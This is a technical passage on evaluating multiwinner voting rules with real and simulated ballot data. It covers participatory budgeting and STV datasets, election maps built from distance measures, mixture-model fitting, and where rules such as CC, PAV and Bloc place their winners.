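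Chingoma and colleagues also used 152 sets of approvals based on opinions of the United States Supreme Court. Each has 8 to 11 candidates and 60 to 277 voters, which is consistent with the justices being the candidates and the court's cases the voters. Nobody in this data was choosing a committee, and the "voters" have no interests that a committee could represent. The data is still a hard test because, with three or more seats, nearly every candidate has the n/k approvals (n voters, k seats) needed to form a cohesive group. This was less common in the French data. The researchers focused on the court data partly because it showed the differences between rules more clearly, so their main results come from the real source that less resembles an election.

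### Rankings: PrefLib and the Scottish councils

PrefLib, which Nicholas Mattei and Toby Walsh founded in 2013, collects many kinds of preference data. *Solving Hard Control Problems in Voting Systems via Integer Programming* (2014) reports that it held over 3,000 datasets, including city elections in Dublin and Glasgow, trade union votes, skating championships, search engine results and hotel reviews. PrefLib also contains the French and court data, and the Electoral Reform Society's ranked ballots that Tideman and Plassmann used to test the spatial model.

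Much of this material is unsuitable for comparing committee rules. *Drawing a Map of Elections* reviewed the collection at the end of 2020 and rejected 200 Netflix elections because each had only three or four movies. It also left out files from Oakland and San Francisco because they contained invalid ballots that listed the same candidate three times. Collections with many files can also dominate an average, so Faliszewski and colleagues took at most ten files from each in their study of top-truncated elections.

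Scotland's local elections are closer to the subject, since they use STV to fill several seats at once. *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?* (McCune and Wilson, 2026) describes a collection of 1,128 such elections, most of which fill three or four seats. The ballots from 1,100 of them are freely available. The data include real seat numbers and real competition between parties, which often run several candidates to win several seats. However, the committees are small, and the ballots are rankings rather than approval ballots.

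McCune and Wilson studied instant-runoff voting, the single-winner version of STV, in contests between three candidates. Only three of the Scottish elections had exactly three candidates, so they eliminated candidates one by one, as the rule itself does, until three remained. They also built a version of the data that keeps only one candidate per party, to make it more like single-winner elections. This suits their question, but the Scottish data is valuable for committee rules because voters can support several candidates from the same party, and this version removes that feature.

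### How researchers alter the ballots

Researchers usually turn a participatory budgeting vote into a committee election by ignoring what the projects cost. In the example file that accompanies the Pabulib format, ten voters choose among five projects with a budget of 2,500. The two most popular projects, with six and five approvals, cost 2,400 together, and the same amount would also pay for three projects costing 600, 800 and 1,000. Without costs, the experimenter has to decide whether there are two seats or three. With three, AV elects the top two projects and one with four approvals, at a total cost of at least 3,000, which is over the budget. Voters may also have rejected a project because it was too expensive, and removing the costs hides that reason. Ignoring costs is still common. Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval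 Elections*, found 18 papers from 2025 that cited Pabulib and ran experiments, and only 12 of them were about participatory budgeting.

Researchers also have to convert points, ratings and rankings into approvals. In the same study, a jury member at the International Chopin Piano Competition counts as approving a pianist if they gave more than 20 of 25 points. A Eurovision juror counts as approving every entry on their list of favorites. On Pol.is, a website where users react to one another's comments, support counts as approval, and no reaction counts the same as rejection. Researchers choose the cutoff, and one set of ratings by 423 movie viewers became three elections, with approval starting at 4, 4.5 or 5 stars.

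Converting points to approvals can change which projects win. Faliszewski, Flis and their colleagues took elections where residents had distributed points among projects, counted every positive score as an approval, and ran the rules again. Under Equal Shares, 78 to 87 percent of the money spent in the first run went to projects that also won in the second. Under the usual city rule, which funds projects in order of total votes while the money lasts, the figure was 26 to 56 percent.

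Cutting a ranking at some position assumes that voters approve everyone above the cut and nobody below it. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* contradicts this with French data containing both rankings and approvals, in which many voters ranked a candidate they disapproved of above one they approved. The paper includes a caution that how the survey collected preferences may have influenced the results. If so, a voter's approvals depend partly on the survey's design, and an experimenter can't recover them from a ranking alone.

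Large elections are slow to analyze, so researchers often sample from them. Faliszewski and colleagues did so when computing their indices of agreement and polarization for any election with more than 200 candidates or more than 1,000 voters. Sampling matters most for axioms that depend on a threshold. Suppose there are ten seats, and 9.5 percent of a large electorate approve a losing candidate and no committee member. JR protects groups of at least 10 percent, so it does not protect this group. But a random sample of 1,000 voters includes at least 100 of its members about three times in ten, and the committee then violates JR. Sampling has a more drastic effect on Polkadot's data, because a random 1,000 of the 30,000 voters would include only about one of the 31 who hold most of the tokens. An analysis that gives all ballots equal weight, as the definitions in that study do, ignores the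 concentration of wealth entirely.

Sampling candidates shortens the ballots and leaves some empty. If the experimenter keeps 50 of 100 projects at random, 12 percent of ballots become empty when each voter approves three projects, and half do when each approves one. Removing the empty ballots makes the electorate look more decided than it was and lowers n/k, so smaller groups can count as cohesive. Pabulib files normally contain no record of residents who liked none of the projects, because the format sets the minimum length of an approval ballot to one unless a city specifies otherwise.

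### What real ballots do not show

Limits on ballot length can hide the preferences that distinguish the rules. In Wrocław, each resident picks one project per contest, so a voter contributes at most one point under AV, PAV and CC alike. All three rules therefore elect the k projects with the most votes, and this committee always satisfies JR. If a losing project had n/k supporters, each of the k winners would have at least as many, and since nobody votes twice, there would be more than n voters. Such an election can't show which rule is more proportional, even if the residents have strong shared interests. Faliszewski, Mertlová and their colleagues found that Pabulib elections generally have little agreement and little polarization, and they suggest that short ballots may be the reason. Two residents with similar tastes can easily pick different projects if each may choose only a few out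 of 100.

A missing approval is also hard to interpret, because the ballots don't show whether a voter rejected a candidate or didn't know enough about it. Few token holders can have examined a thousand validators, and Boehmer, Brill and their colleagues call assessing them a challenging task. Voters on Polkadot approve fewer than ten candidates on average although they may approve 16, so the limit alone does not explain their short ballots. It may be reasonable to treat two members of a parliament who reject the same proposal as agreeing, since every member knows the proposals, but two residents who don't approve the same participatory budgeting project may not have read about it.

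Voters also respond to the voting rule. Polkadot rewards them for approving winners, and under sequential Phragmén a large company gains little by spreading its tokens over candidates who already have plenty of support. Under AV, it could approve 16 of its own candidates and give each its full weight. The Polkadot study applied AV to ballots cast under another rule, so AV's committees might be less proportional, or more, if voters had known it would be used. In *The New Mathematics of Democracy*, Flanigan and Volić (2026) acknowledge that the same criticism applies to research that uses about 3,000 ranked elections from the United States, Scotland and Australia to evaluate rules those elections did not use. Candidates respond to the rule too. For example, Scottish parties decide how many people to nominate knowing that the votes will be counted under STV.

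For most of the data, the analyst chooses the committee size. Polkadot and Scotland elect real committees, but France elects one president, and cities have a budget to spend instead of seats to fill. Chingoma and colleagues tried every size from two to seven on the French and court data. Suppose a fifth of the voters approve only one candidate, whom nobody else supports. With four seats or fewer, JR doesn't require electing that candidate, because a group needs at least a quarter of the voters to qualify. With five or more, it does. The analyst's choice of size therefore determines whether leaving out that candidate violates JR, even though the ballots are the same.

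### Electorates built from surveys

Surveys are a compromise between recorded ballots and invented voters. Flanigan and Volić describe research that uses the distribution of opinions in large American surveys, such as the Cooperative Election Study, which asks respondents about ideology, party and current political disputes. The researchers position simulated voters according to the answers and generate ballots from those positions. This replaces the uniform square or bell curve of the usual spatial model with an observed distribution. Unlike recorded ballots, the simulated ones aren't limited to the candidates, ballot format or voting rule of a past election.

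Turning opinions into ballots still requires a model, and its details can decide the result. One study of this kind found that Condorcet methods, which elect a candidate who beats every rival in a majority vote, choose moderate candidates more often than instant-runoff voting does. It assumed that everyone votes, ranks all the candidates and knows exactly where they stand. In a later study, some voters abstained, others misjudged the candidates' positions, and about 35 percent ranked only one candidate, the rate observed in real elections. The difference between the methods then largely disappeared.

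## How closely the models match real ballots

To compare a model's ballots with recorded ones, researchers need a measure of how far apart two elections are. Because the voters and candidates usually differ, two elections count as the same if renaming the candidates and reordering the voters turns one into the other. Szufa and colleagues defined such a measure and used it to draw a map of simulated and real elections. Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues instead took one real election at a time, estimated each model's parameters from some of that election's ballots, and compared the fitted model's output with ballots they had set aside.

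### Comparing elections by their approval scores

The approvalwise vector of an election lists the share of voters who approve each candidate, from highest to lowest. In the nine-voter election, two thirds of the voters approve each of a, b and c, and one third approve d, so the vector is (0.67, 0.67, 0.67, 0.33). The approvalwise distance between two elections with equally many candidates is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding entries of their vectors. If every voter instead tossed a fair coin to decide whether to approve each of the four candidates, the vector in a large electorate would be close to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), at a distance of about 4 × 1/6 ≈ 0.67. The largest possible distance is m, the number of candidates, between an election where nobody approves anyone and one where everybody approves everyone.

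Suppose voters approve a share p of the m candidates on average. If all ballots are identical, pm candidates have a share of 1 and the others have 0. Under p-IC, every candidate has a share of p. The distance between the two is

pm · (1 − p) + (1 − p)m · p = 2mp(1 − p),

or 18 with 100 candidates and p = 0.1. No election with the same average ballot length is further from p-IC. The resampling model covers the range in between evenly. Its distance from identical ballots is φ times 2mp(1 − p), and its distance from p-IC is 1 − φ times the same amount. Two resampling elections with the same φ but different values of p are m times the difference in p apart.

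The parameters p and φ therefore work like map coordinates. Szufa and colleagues generated 241 resampling elections with 100 candidates and 1,000 voters each. They used an algorithm to place these as points in a plane, with distances as close as possible to the approvalwise distances. The points formed a regular grid, with more approvals toward the top and more agreement toward the right. When they added elections from the other models to the map, the disjoint elections fell in the lower half and the spatial elections in the left half.

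The approvalwise distance is a faster substitute for an exact measure, the isomorphic Hamming distance. The exact measure considers every way of matching the candidates and voters of one election with those of another, counts the ballot entries that differ, and takes the smallest total. Computing it is NP-hard, so Szufa and colleagues could compare the two distances only on small elections. Across 363 elections with ten candidates and 50 voters, the distances had a correlation of 0.989 and were identical for 67 percent of election pairs. In Szufa's later check with 413 elections, the correlation was lowest, at 0.966, for pairs that included an impartial culture election.

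The approvalwise distance can be smaller than the exact distance per voter, but never larger. If two paired candidates have 30 and 20 approvals, at least ten ballot entries must differ, however the voters are paired. Elections that are far apart on the map are therefore different, but elections that are close together may be different too.

### Where real budgeting votes fall

Szufa and colleagues added 44 Pabulib elections to the map, each cut to 50 randomly chosen projects and 1,000 randomly chosen voters. All 44 fell in the bottom left, where voters approve few candidates and agree little with one another. No project had nearly universal support.

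With ten seats and 1,000 voters, a voter belongs to a 1-cohesive group if they and at least 99 others approve the same candidate. Nearly everyone does in most of the simulated elections, but many residents in the Pabulib elections do not. The simulated elections also range from having no cohesive groups to having groups entitled to all ten seats, while the Pabulib groups are entitled to few. Szufa and colleagues concluded that simulating the Pabulib data well would probably require new models, and that it matters how proportional rules treat groups entitled to only a few seats, because those are the groups that occur in the Pabulib elections.

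Limiting the sample to 50 projects exaggerates the contrast somewhat. Deleting a popular project can remove a cohesive group but never create one, so some residents who belonged to a cohesive group in the full election do not belong to one in the sample.

The map can guide the choice of parameters. If we take the region around the real elections to be p below 0.2 and φ above 0.5, only one in ten of the uniform parameter draws in *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* falls there. The paper also ran its method on Pabulib data, but only on elections where voters approved at least three projects on average, which excludes those with the shortest ballots.

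Winning committees are also much faster to compute for real elections than for some of the random models. Finding the PAV committee took less than a second for each Pabulib election, as it did for the spatial elections, but 25 minutes for the slowest p-IC election. Resampling elections close to 0.5-IC and disjoint elections with two blocs were slow as well. Running times measured on ballots from these slow models are therefore closer to a worst case than to the time a city's election would take.

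### Elections that look alike on the map

The approvalwise distance depends only on how many voters approve each candidate, not on which voters approve the same ones. Suppose half the voters approve the first 50 of 100 candidates and the other half approve the remaining 50. Every candidate has a share of 0.5, as under 0.5-IC, so the two elections appear at the same place on the map. By a rough calculation, even if the voters in the two elections are paired as closely as possible, their ballots still differ on about 45 of the 100 candidates. The overall correlation can be high despite such cases because most pairs of elections in the check differ widely in the number of approvals, which affects both distances.

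The difference affects how many voters a committee represents. If five parties of about equal size run 20 candidates each, about 20 percent of voters approve each candidate, as under 0.2-IC. With ten seats, AV leaves about 80 percent of voters in the party election without an approved member, compared with about 11 percent under 0.2-IC.

Even the share of voters in cohesive groups depends only partly on an election's position on the map. Suppose 30 percent of voters approve each of three candidates, and no other candidate reaches the 10 percent needed for a group. The share of voters in cohesive groups is then 30 percent if the same people approve all three, but 90 percent if nobody approves more than one of them.

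Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues designed a second map to address these problems. They wanted to separate agreement from ballot length, since the older map places a unanimous election with 10 percent of candidates approved far from a unanimous one with 50 percent approved. Their measure of agreement treats each ballot as a list of zeros and ones and takes the average correlation between two voters' ballots. When both ballots approve a share p of the candidates, the correlation is

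1 − d / (2mp(1 − p)),

where d is the number of candidates on which they differ. The denominator is the same expression as before, and it is also the expected number of differences between two p-IC ballots. Identical ballots therefore have a correlation of 1, and ballots that differ as much as independent ones have a correlation of 0.

The other two measures build on this one. Polarization is the increase in average agreement when a clustering program divides the voters into the two most like-minded groups it can find. Diversity is 1 minus the average agreement within groups when the program divides the voters into one, two, three, four and five groups in turn. On the older map, two equal, opposed camps are in the same place as p-IC with p = 0.5, and four equal parties are in the same place as p-IC with p = 0.25. In tests with 60 voters and 60 candidates, the new measures separated both pairs:

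| Election | Agreement | Diversity | Polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal, opposed camps | 0.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| p-IC with p = 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| Four equal parties | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| p-IC with p = 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

On the new map, simulated elections form a triangle with unanimity, p-IC and two opposed camps at its corners. Resampling elections lie along the edge between unanimity and p-IC. Spatial elections in a square are close to the p-IC corner, and party-list elections lie toward the corner with two opposed camps. Most real elections have very little polarization and more diversity than agreement, so by these measures they look more like p-IC than like party-list elections. Among the real elections, the Polkadot elections show relatively high agreement and the French presidential ballots relatively high polarization.

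However, an election with low polarization can still have blocs, because the index measures only division into two. The researchers acknowledge this and leave an index for three or more camps to later work. By their formulas, an election with ten equal parties, in which every voter is completely loyal to one party, has a polarization of only 0.11 and a diversity of 0.78. This puts it much closer to p-IC than to two opposed camps.

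Szufa looked for blocs more directly by plotting the individual ballots of four 2022 elections in Warsaw, one citywide and three in districts, with similar ballots close together. Blocs appear as separate clusters in plots of disjoint elections with little noise, but the Warsaw plots had no separate clusters. When similarity was measured by Hamming distance, the plots had a dense center of ballots with only one project. Any two of these ballots differ on at most two projects, even if they have no project in common.

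### Fitting models to an election's ballots

Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues compared the models with a common yardstick, the independent approval model. In its full form, every candidate has a separate approval probability, and each voter decides on each candidate independently. Restricted versions divide the candidates into a few groups and give each group one probability. The familiar models fit into a hierarchy, in which each can produce everything the previous one can:

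| Model | Approval probabilities | Best fit to a given set of ballots |
|---|---|---|
| p-IC | One for all candidates | The share of all ballot entries that are approvals |
| Hamming noise | One for the central candidates, and 1 minus it for the rest | Center: the candidates at least half the voters approve; φ = h/(mn − h) |
| Resampling | Two, chosen freely | Sort candidates by approvals, try every cutoff between the two groups |
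| Full model | One per candidate | Each candidate's share of approvals |

Here h is the total number of entries in which the ballots differ from the central ballot. "Best fit" means the maximum-likelihood parameters, which make the observed ballots most probable. The noise model includes p-IC because its central ballot may be empty, in which case every candidate is equally likely to be approved. In most of the Pabulib elections that Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues examined, no project had the support of more than half the voters, so the best-fitting central ballot is empty and the noise model does no better than p-IC.

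The full model reproduces every candidate's expected share, so it lies almost exactly on top of the real election on the approvalwise map. But it can still generate ballots with very different frequencies from the real ones. For the nine-voter election, the fitted probabilities are 2/3 for a, b and c and 1/3 for d. The model therefore generates the ballot {a, b, c} with probability 20 percent and {d} with probability 1 percent, while in the real election 67 percent of voters cast {a, b, c} and 33 percent cast {d}.

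A mixture of two full models can match these ballots exactly. One component always approves a, b and c and has weight 2/3. The other approves only d and has weight 1/3. The researchers used expectation maximization to find such components. This method starts from a guess and alternates two steps. The first step calculates the probability that each ballot came from each component. The second re-estimates each component's weight and approval probabilities, counting each ballot in proportion to the probabilities from the first step.

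Suppose the initial guess gives component A a probability of 0.6 for a, b and c and 0.4 for d, gives component B the reverse, and weights the two components equally. Each {a, b, c} ballot then has an 84 percent probability of coming from A, and each {d} ballot has the same probability of coming from B. The new estimates for A are 0.91 for a, b and c and 0.09 for d. After one more round, they are above 0.99 and below 0.01, respectively. With real ballots, the procedure may stop at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall, so the result can depend on the starting guess.

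The researchers also used Bayesian learning, which starts by treating every value of each parameter as equally likely and then estimates which values are plausible given the ballots. Unlike maximum likelihood, it never assigns a probability of zero to a candidate who got no approvals in the sample.

### Results on 271 budgeting elections

The experiment covered the 271 Pabulib elections with approval ballots and at least 2,000 voters. For each election, the researchers set aside 1,000 random ballots and fitted the models to the rest, or to 20,000 of the rest in larger elections. They then generated 1,000 ballots from each fitted model and paired them with the 1,000 real ballots so as to minimize the average number of projects on which paired ballots differed. They call this minimum average the absolute distance. It involves no renaming of projects, because the real and generated ballots cover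 the same ones.

Two random samples of real ballots from the same election differ, so even a perfect model would not score zero. The researchers measured this baseline difference for each election and divided the absolute distance by it. The resulting relative distance is close to 1 if the model's ballots are as similar to the real ones as another sample of real ballots would be.

Judging a fit requires both the absolute and the relative distance. A relative distance of 2 looks poor, but if the baseline is 0.25, paired ballots differ on only half a project on average. Conversely, a relative distance below 1.2 may go with an absolute distance of 10. If voters approve ten projects on average, paired ballots then share only about half their approvals, mostly because the voters themselves vary so much. Raw likelihood does not distinguish these cases. Its correlation with the absolute distance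 was 0.993, but its correlation with the relative distance was only moderate and negative, so it mainly reflects how long and varied an election's ballots are.

Among single-component models, p-IC was clearly the worst. Resampling, which uses two probabilities, gave most of the improvement over p-IC, and the full model was somewhat better. The researchers write that a single component is rarely enough, but do not say how many elections it was enough for. Their example of one where it was is an Amsterdam election with 38 projects, in which ballot lengths roughly follow a bell curve.

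Ballot length is the main reason for the failures. In a single independent model, the variance of ballot length is the sum of p(1 − p) over all candidates, where p is a candidate's approval probability, so it cannot exceed the average length. If half the residents approved two projects and half approved 14, the fitted model would have an average of eight and a standard deviation of at most 2.8, and most of its ballots would have lengths that no real ballot has. Ballot lengths in the 2020 election in Warsaw's Ochota district also have two peaks, though not necessarily at two and 14. Those in the 2018 election in the Bielany district have one peak and a long tail, which a single independent model cannot reproduce either.

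Mixtures matched both elections much better and had lower distances across the collection. The best model for an election was often a mixture of four full models found by expectation maximization, and sometimes a four-component mixture from the Bayesian method. The researchers tried at most four components, so their results show that several components help but not how many would be enough. The Bayesian method often did worse with four full components than with three because it had trouble distinguishing the components.

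Some elections had high absolute and relative distances under every model. The researchers conclude that either mixtures of independent models or their own algorithms are inadequate for these elections. The absolute distance generally rose with ballot length. For ballots of the same length, it tended to be lower when voters approved a larger share of the projects. Elections from different cities fell in different parts of the plot, so the researchers recommend using several cities in experiments on Pabulib data.

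Limits on ballot length are also hard to model. If each resident may choose only one of many projects, the best single component produces about 37 percent empty ballots and 26 percent with two or more approvals. An independent approval model gives every ballot the same length only if each approval probability is 0 or 1, so an exact match would need a separate component for each project.

### What a good fit allows

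A good fit on held-out ballots shows that the model has not simply memorized its training ballots. But the held-out ballots come from the same group of residents, voting on the same projects on the same occasion. Each fitted probability belongs to a particular project. A four-component mixture for the 51 projects in Ochota has 207 parameters, including the mixture weights, and most of them won't apply to the city's next vote because the projects will be different.

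To simulate future votes, an experimenter would also need a rule for drawing the probabilities, and a good fit does not provide one. The simulated mixtures on the map by Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues use probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so their voters approve about half of the candidates, far more than most residents do in a budgeting vote.

A fitted model has little advantage over the recorded ballots for copying one past election, because drawing real ballots at random achieves the baseline distance by definition, without any estimation. The model is useful when the experimenter wants to change something, for instance to enlarge one component and see how a rule responds, or to generate many more voters without repeating the same ballots. The researchers emphasize this kind of control.

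A small average distance also doesn't guarantee that the model preserves the groups relevant to proportionality. With ten seats, JR protects groups of a tenth of the voters, and four components cannot represent ten such groups separately. If several groups end up in one component, each simulated voter in it approves each of the groups' favorite projects independently, so a minority that AV would have left out may no longer appear as a bloc in the simulated ballots.

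## How the choice of model changes the committees elected

Three experiments compare the committees that voting rules elect under different models. Elkind and colleagues generated rankings from a spatial model and recorded where each rule's winners are in the plane. Godziszewski and colleagues did the same with approval ballots and varied how voters turn distances into approvals. Faliszewski and colleagues used six statistical cultures, two of them spatial, and measured how far apart the committees elected by different rules are.

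### Rankings in the plane

Elkind and colleagues placed 200 voters and 200 candidates in the plane and had each rule elect 20 candidates. They generated 10,000 elections for each combination of rule and distribution, using the four distributions described earlier (a uniform square, a uniform disc, one bell-shaped cluster and four equal clusters). They divided the plane into small cells and shaded each cell by the number of winners it contained across the 10,000 elections.

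Two of their seven rules have not come up yet. The Monroe rule works like CC, except that every committee member must represent about the same number of voters, in this case exactly ten. HarmonicBorda applies PAV's weights to rankings. A voter's highest-ranked committee member contributes all of their Borda points, the next contributes half of theirs, the one after that a third, and so on. In 2017 Elkind and colleagues mistakenly published the HarmonicBorda results as those of a version of PAV, so the original paper does not show where PAV places its winners. They corrected the mistake in 2019.

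The shaded pictures can mislead, as with SNTV. Over 10,000 elections, its winners follow the distribution of the voters more closely than those of any other rule. But the average candidate gets only one first place, and by a rough calculation three are enough for a seat, so in a single election the winners stand where there happen to be many voters and few rival candidates. These places change from one election to the next, so the average looks perfectly proportional.

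The researchers therefore also counted how many winners stood in each quadrant of the plane and calculated the variance of the four counts. All four distributions are symmetric, so a balanced committee has about five members in each quadrant. If the variance is the average squared deviation from five, a split of 6, 6, 4 and 4 has a variance of 1, and a split of 11, 7, 1 and 1 has a variance of 18. The table shows the averages over all elections:

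| Rule | Where the winners stand | Square | Disc | One cluster | Four clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monroe | Spread out, more of them near edges | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| CC | Spread out, more of them near edges | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| STV | Much like the voters | 0.99 | 1.07 | 1.15 | 1.04 |
| HarmonicBorda | Evenly over the central area | 1.32 | 1.39 | 1.46 | 1.29 |
| SNTV | Like the voters, but only on average | 3.29 | 3.22 | 3.28 | 2.79 |
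| k-Borda | Close together at the center | 4.61 | 4.65 | 4.74 | 3.65 |
| Bloc | In lopsided groups, often near edges | 17.79 | 17.15 | 18.71 | 9.66 |

Twenty candidates picked at random would have an average variance of 3.75, or 5 if the formula divides by three instead of four, so SNTV is not much more balanced than random selection. The similar figure for k-Borda is harmless because its winners all stand near the point where the quadrants meet, and small random shifts move several of them across a boundary.

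The rules come in the same order under all four distributions, but the locations of their winners change. In the square and the disc, a candidate near an edge has fewer rivals nearby, but also fewer voters. Under CC, this tradeoff favors candidates close to the edge but not right on it. CC also rarely elects two candidates who stand close together, so a strip with few winners lies next to the strip with many. With four clusters, the same effect concentrates CC's winners at the cluster centers and leaves few just outside them. Each committee looks diverse, but CC consistently disadvantages candidates in certain places, which vary with the distribution.

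Bloc is the most sensitive rule, because neighboring candidates share most of their supporters and tend to win or lose together. Under the single cluster, Bloc elects fewer candidates from the center than from a ring around it. Elkind and colleagues attribute this to competition in the center, which has the most voters but also the most candidates, who take votes from one another. Candidates in the ring get votes from the center, the ring itself and voters farther out, who have few candidates near them.

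Bloc's variance is about half as large with four clusters, but this probably overstates the improvement because the clusters are centered on the axes, so a quadrant boundary runs through the middle of each one. Even if Bloc elected all 20 members from one cluster, they would fall into two quadrants.

Changing the committee size on the disc to 10 or 30 made little difference to the SNTV and STV results. The areas containing the winners under Bloc, HarmonicBorda and k-Borda grew or shrank but kept their shape. With ten seats, the winners under CC formed two distinct rings, so the researchers warn that their findings on CC and Monroe may not apply to very small committees.

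Replacing a slow rule with a fast approximation can change the committees as much as changing the distribution does. Sequential CC, which adds one candidate at a time, always starts with the candidate who has the most Borda points. This candidate is near the center, so the pictures show a dark spot there under every distribution. Algorithm P, another approximation, guarantees at least 78 percent of the best possible CC score for 20 seats, compared with 63 percent for sequential CC. Yet its committees in the square are less well spread out, with a variance of 2.55 against 1.02 for sequential CC.

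All these results are for candidates who resemble voters. In an additional test, the researchers drew candidates from [−3, 1] × [−3, 1] and voters from [−1, 3] × [−1, 3], so the candidates' square covered only a quarter of the voters' square. CC and Monroe had been almost indistinguishable, but now CC spread its winners over the shared area, while Monroe elected more candidates near the corner closest to the remaining voters. Monroe limits how many voters one member can represent, so a large group of distant voters needs several members, whereas under CC one member can represent them all.

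### How voters form approval ballots

Godziszewski and colleagues applied the same method to approval ballots, with 100 voters, 100 candidates, ten seats and 2,000 elections per setting. They used three distributions: a uniform square from −3 to 3, the two unequal clusters described earlier, and the two partly overlapping squares, also described earlier. In some settings, voters approved the nearest ten candidates or every candidate within a radius of 0.7 or 1. In others, each voter had a random ballot length from 1 to 100 or a random radius from 0 to 3. For the two clusters, they also ran settings in which candidates had the radii instead of voters.

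They report, as their most obvious and perhaps most important finding, that the results of every rule could change greatly with how voters formed their ballots, even if nobody's position changed.

AV is usually considered the rule for finding individually excellent candidates. Godziszewski and colleagues argue that such candidates should be similar to one another, so in a uniform square they should be close together in the middle. AV elects candidates in the middle only if ballot lengths or radii are random. With a random radius between 0 and 3, a voter approves a candidate at distance d with probability 1 − d/3, so the candidates with the smallest average distance to voters score highest. With a fixed radius of 1, all candidates at least 1 from every edge have the same expected number of approvals, and chance decides which of them win. The researchers conclude that AV may be poor at finding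 individually excellent candidates, or that approval ballots may contain too little information to identify them.

The random ballot lengths also show where PAV places its winners in the plane. Suppose the committee members stand at positions p₁ < p₂ < … in a voter's ranking. The voter approves the member at position pₜ with probability (101 − pₜ)/100, and in that case also approves the t − 1 members ranked higher. This member then adds 1/t to the PAV score, so the voter's expected contribution is

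(1/1) · (101 − p₁)/100 + (1/2) · (101 − p₂)/100 + (1/3) · (101 − p₃)/100 + …

Apart from a constant, this is one hundredth of the HarmonicBorda score. PAV's pictures therefore matched those of HarmonicBorda in the earlier experiment, with winners spread evenly over the central area. If voters instead approve the ten nearest candidates, PAV favors the corners of the square. In the two-cluster electorate, the same approval model leads PAV to elect fewer candidates from the center of the larger cluster than a proportional rule should. These patterns weaken or disappear when voters approve all candidates within a fixed radius.

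Minimax Approval Voting resembled CC in some settings and AV in others. The rule minimizes the largest distance between the committee and any ballot. With ten seats, the distance to a ballot with s approvals, r of them for committee members, is 10 + s − 2r. If all ballots are about the same length, the rule helps the voter with the fewest approved members, which leads to a diverse committee. But if some voters approve many more candidates than others, their ballots influence the result most. With two clusters and a radius of 0.7, a voter at the center of the larger cluster approves about 23 candidates and one at the center of the smaller cluster about 11. The two distances are equal only if the first voter has six more approved members than the second. As a result, Minimax elects mostly candidates from the larger cluster, as AV does.

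The results for the Method of Equal Shares, then called Rule X, fell between those for AV and sequential Phragmén, although its proportionality guarantees are stronger than Phragmén's. This is probably because the version tested left seats empty once no remaining candidate's supporters had enough budget left to elect that candidate. With 100 voters and ten seats, each voter has a budget of 0.1 and electing a candidate takes 1, so a candidate needs at least ten supporters. Candidates in thinly populated areas often have fewer and cannot win.

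CC covered the range of opinions fairly evenly however voters formed their ballots. In the square with a radius of 1, ten winners with no supporters in common would reach at most 87 percent of the voters, so a rule that maximizes coverage has to spread them out. PAV and sequential Phragmén gave practically identical pictures in every setting, even though theorists consider them proportional in quite different senses. However, SNTV's pictures showed that an average over thousands of elections can hide what happens in each one, so the match does not prove that PAV and Phragmén elect the same candidates in the same election.

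Candidate radii affected the committees elected by PAV and Phragmén, but barely affected CC's. When candidates in the smaller cluster had a radius of 1.5 and the others a radius of 1, PAV and Phragmén elected nobody from an area between the two cluster centers. Swapping the radii removed this gap. CC's winners looked similar in both cases.

### The distance between two committees

Faliszewski and colleagues compared the committees within each election. The simplest comparison counts the members two committees share, as the Polkadot study did, but it treats all members they don't share as equally different. For example, on the line from 0 to 1 with a radius of 0.05, one committee could have members at 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95 and another could have members 0.01 to the right of each of these. The committees have no member in common, but each member of the second represents almost the same voters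 as their counterpart in the first.

The researchers therefore first measure the distance between two candidates by their supporters. The Jaccard distance is

1 − (voters who approve both) / (voters who approve at least one).

The distance between two candidates is 0 if the same voters approve both and 1 if no voter approves both. The distance between two committees is the smallest possible total of these distances when each member of one committee is paired with a different member of the other.

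Suppose four voters cast the ballots {p}, {q, s}, {p, r, s} and {q}. To compare the committees {p, q} and {r, s}, we can pair p with r and q with s. Two voters approve p or r, and one of them approves both, so the distance between p and r is 1/2. Three voters approve q or s, and one of them approves both, so the distance between q and s is 2/3, for a total of 7/6. The other pairing gives 2/3 + 1 = 5/3, so the distance between the committees is the smaller total, 7/6. On the line, the two committees that differ by small steps are about 1.7 apart, out of a possible 10.

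The researchers also considered the Hamming distance, which counts the voters who approve exactly one of the two candidates. By this measure, a voter who approves neither is evidence that the candidates are similar. Under p-IC with 100 voters and p = 0.1, an average of 18 voters approve exactly one of two given candidates and one voter approves both. The candidates are therefore 82 percent alike by Hamming distance, but their Jaccard distance is about 0.95. The researchers preferred Jaccard because a missing approval need not mean rejection.

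The ten-party election from the section on blocs shows what this measure reveals about the rules. There, AV gives the largest party all ten seats, CC gives each party one, and PAV gives two to each of the two largest parties and one to each of the next six. Since a party's candidates all have the same supporters, only the number of seats per party matters:

| | AV | PAV | CC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV | 0 | 8 | 9 |
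| PAV | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| CC | 9 | 2 | 0 |

PAV lies between AV and CC, much closer to CC.

To average the distances between committees over many elections, the researchers needed a common scale. They proved that finding the largest possible distance between two committees in an election is NP-hard, so they instead divided by the largest distance between any two committees that their 16 rules elected. A value of 1 therefore means that two rules differ more than any other pair in that election, even if all the rules elect nearly the same committee.

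### Maps of rules

The experiment used 1,000 elections from each of six models, with 100 voters, 100 candidates and ten seats. The models were points on a line with a radius of 0.05, points in a square with a radius of 0.2, resampling, the disjoint model with ten blocs, party-list elections with ten parties, and real ballots from Pabulib. The 1,000 Pabulib elections are repeated samples from only 21 files, those with at least 100 voters, at least 100 projects and an average of at least three approvals per ballot. For each election, the researchers picked one of these files at random and sampled 100 voters and 100 projects from it.

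For each model, the researchers computed the average distance between each pair of rules, then used an algorithm to place the rules as points in a plane, with similar rules close together. Only the relative positions are meaningful, and repeated runs give slightly different maps. They published maps for the disjoint model, the line and Pabulib.

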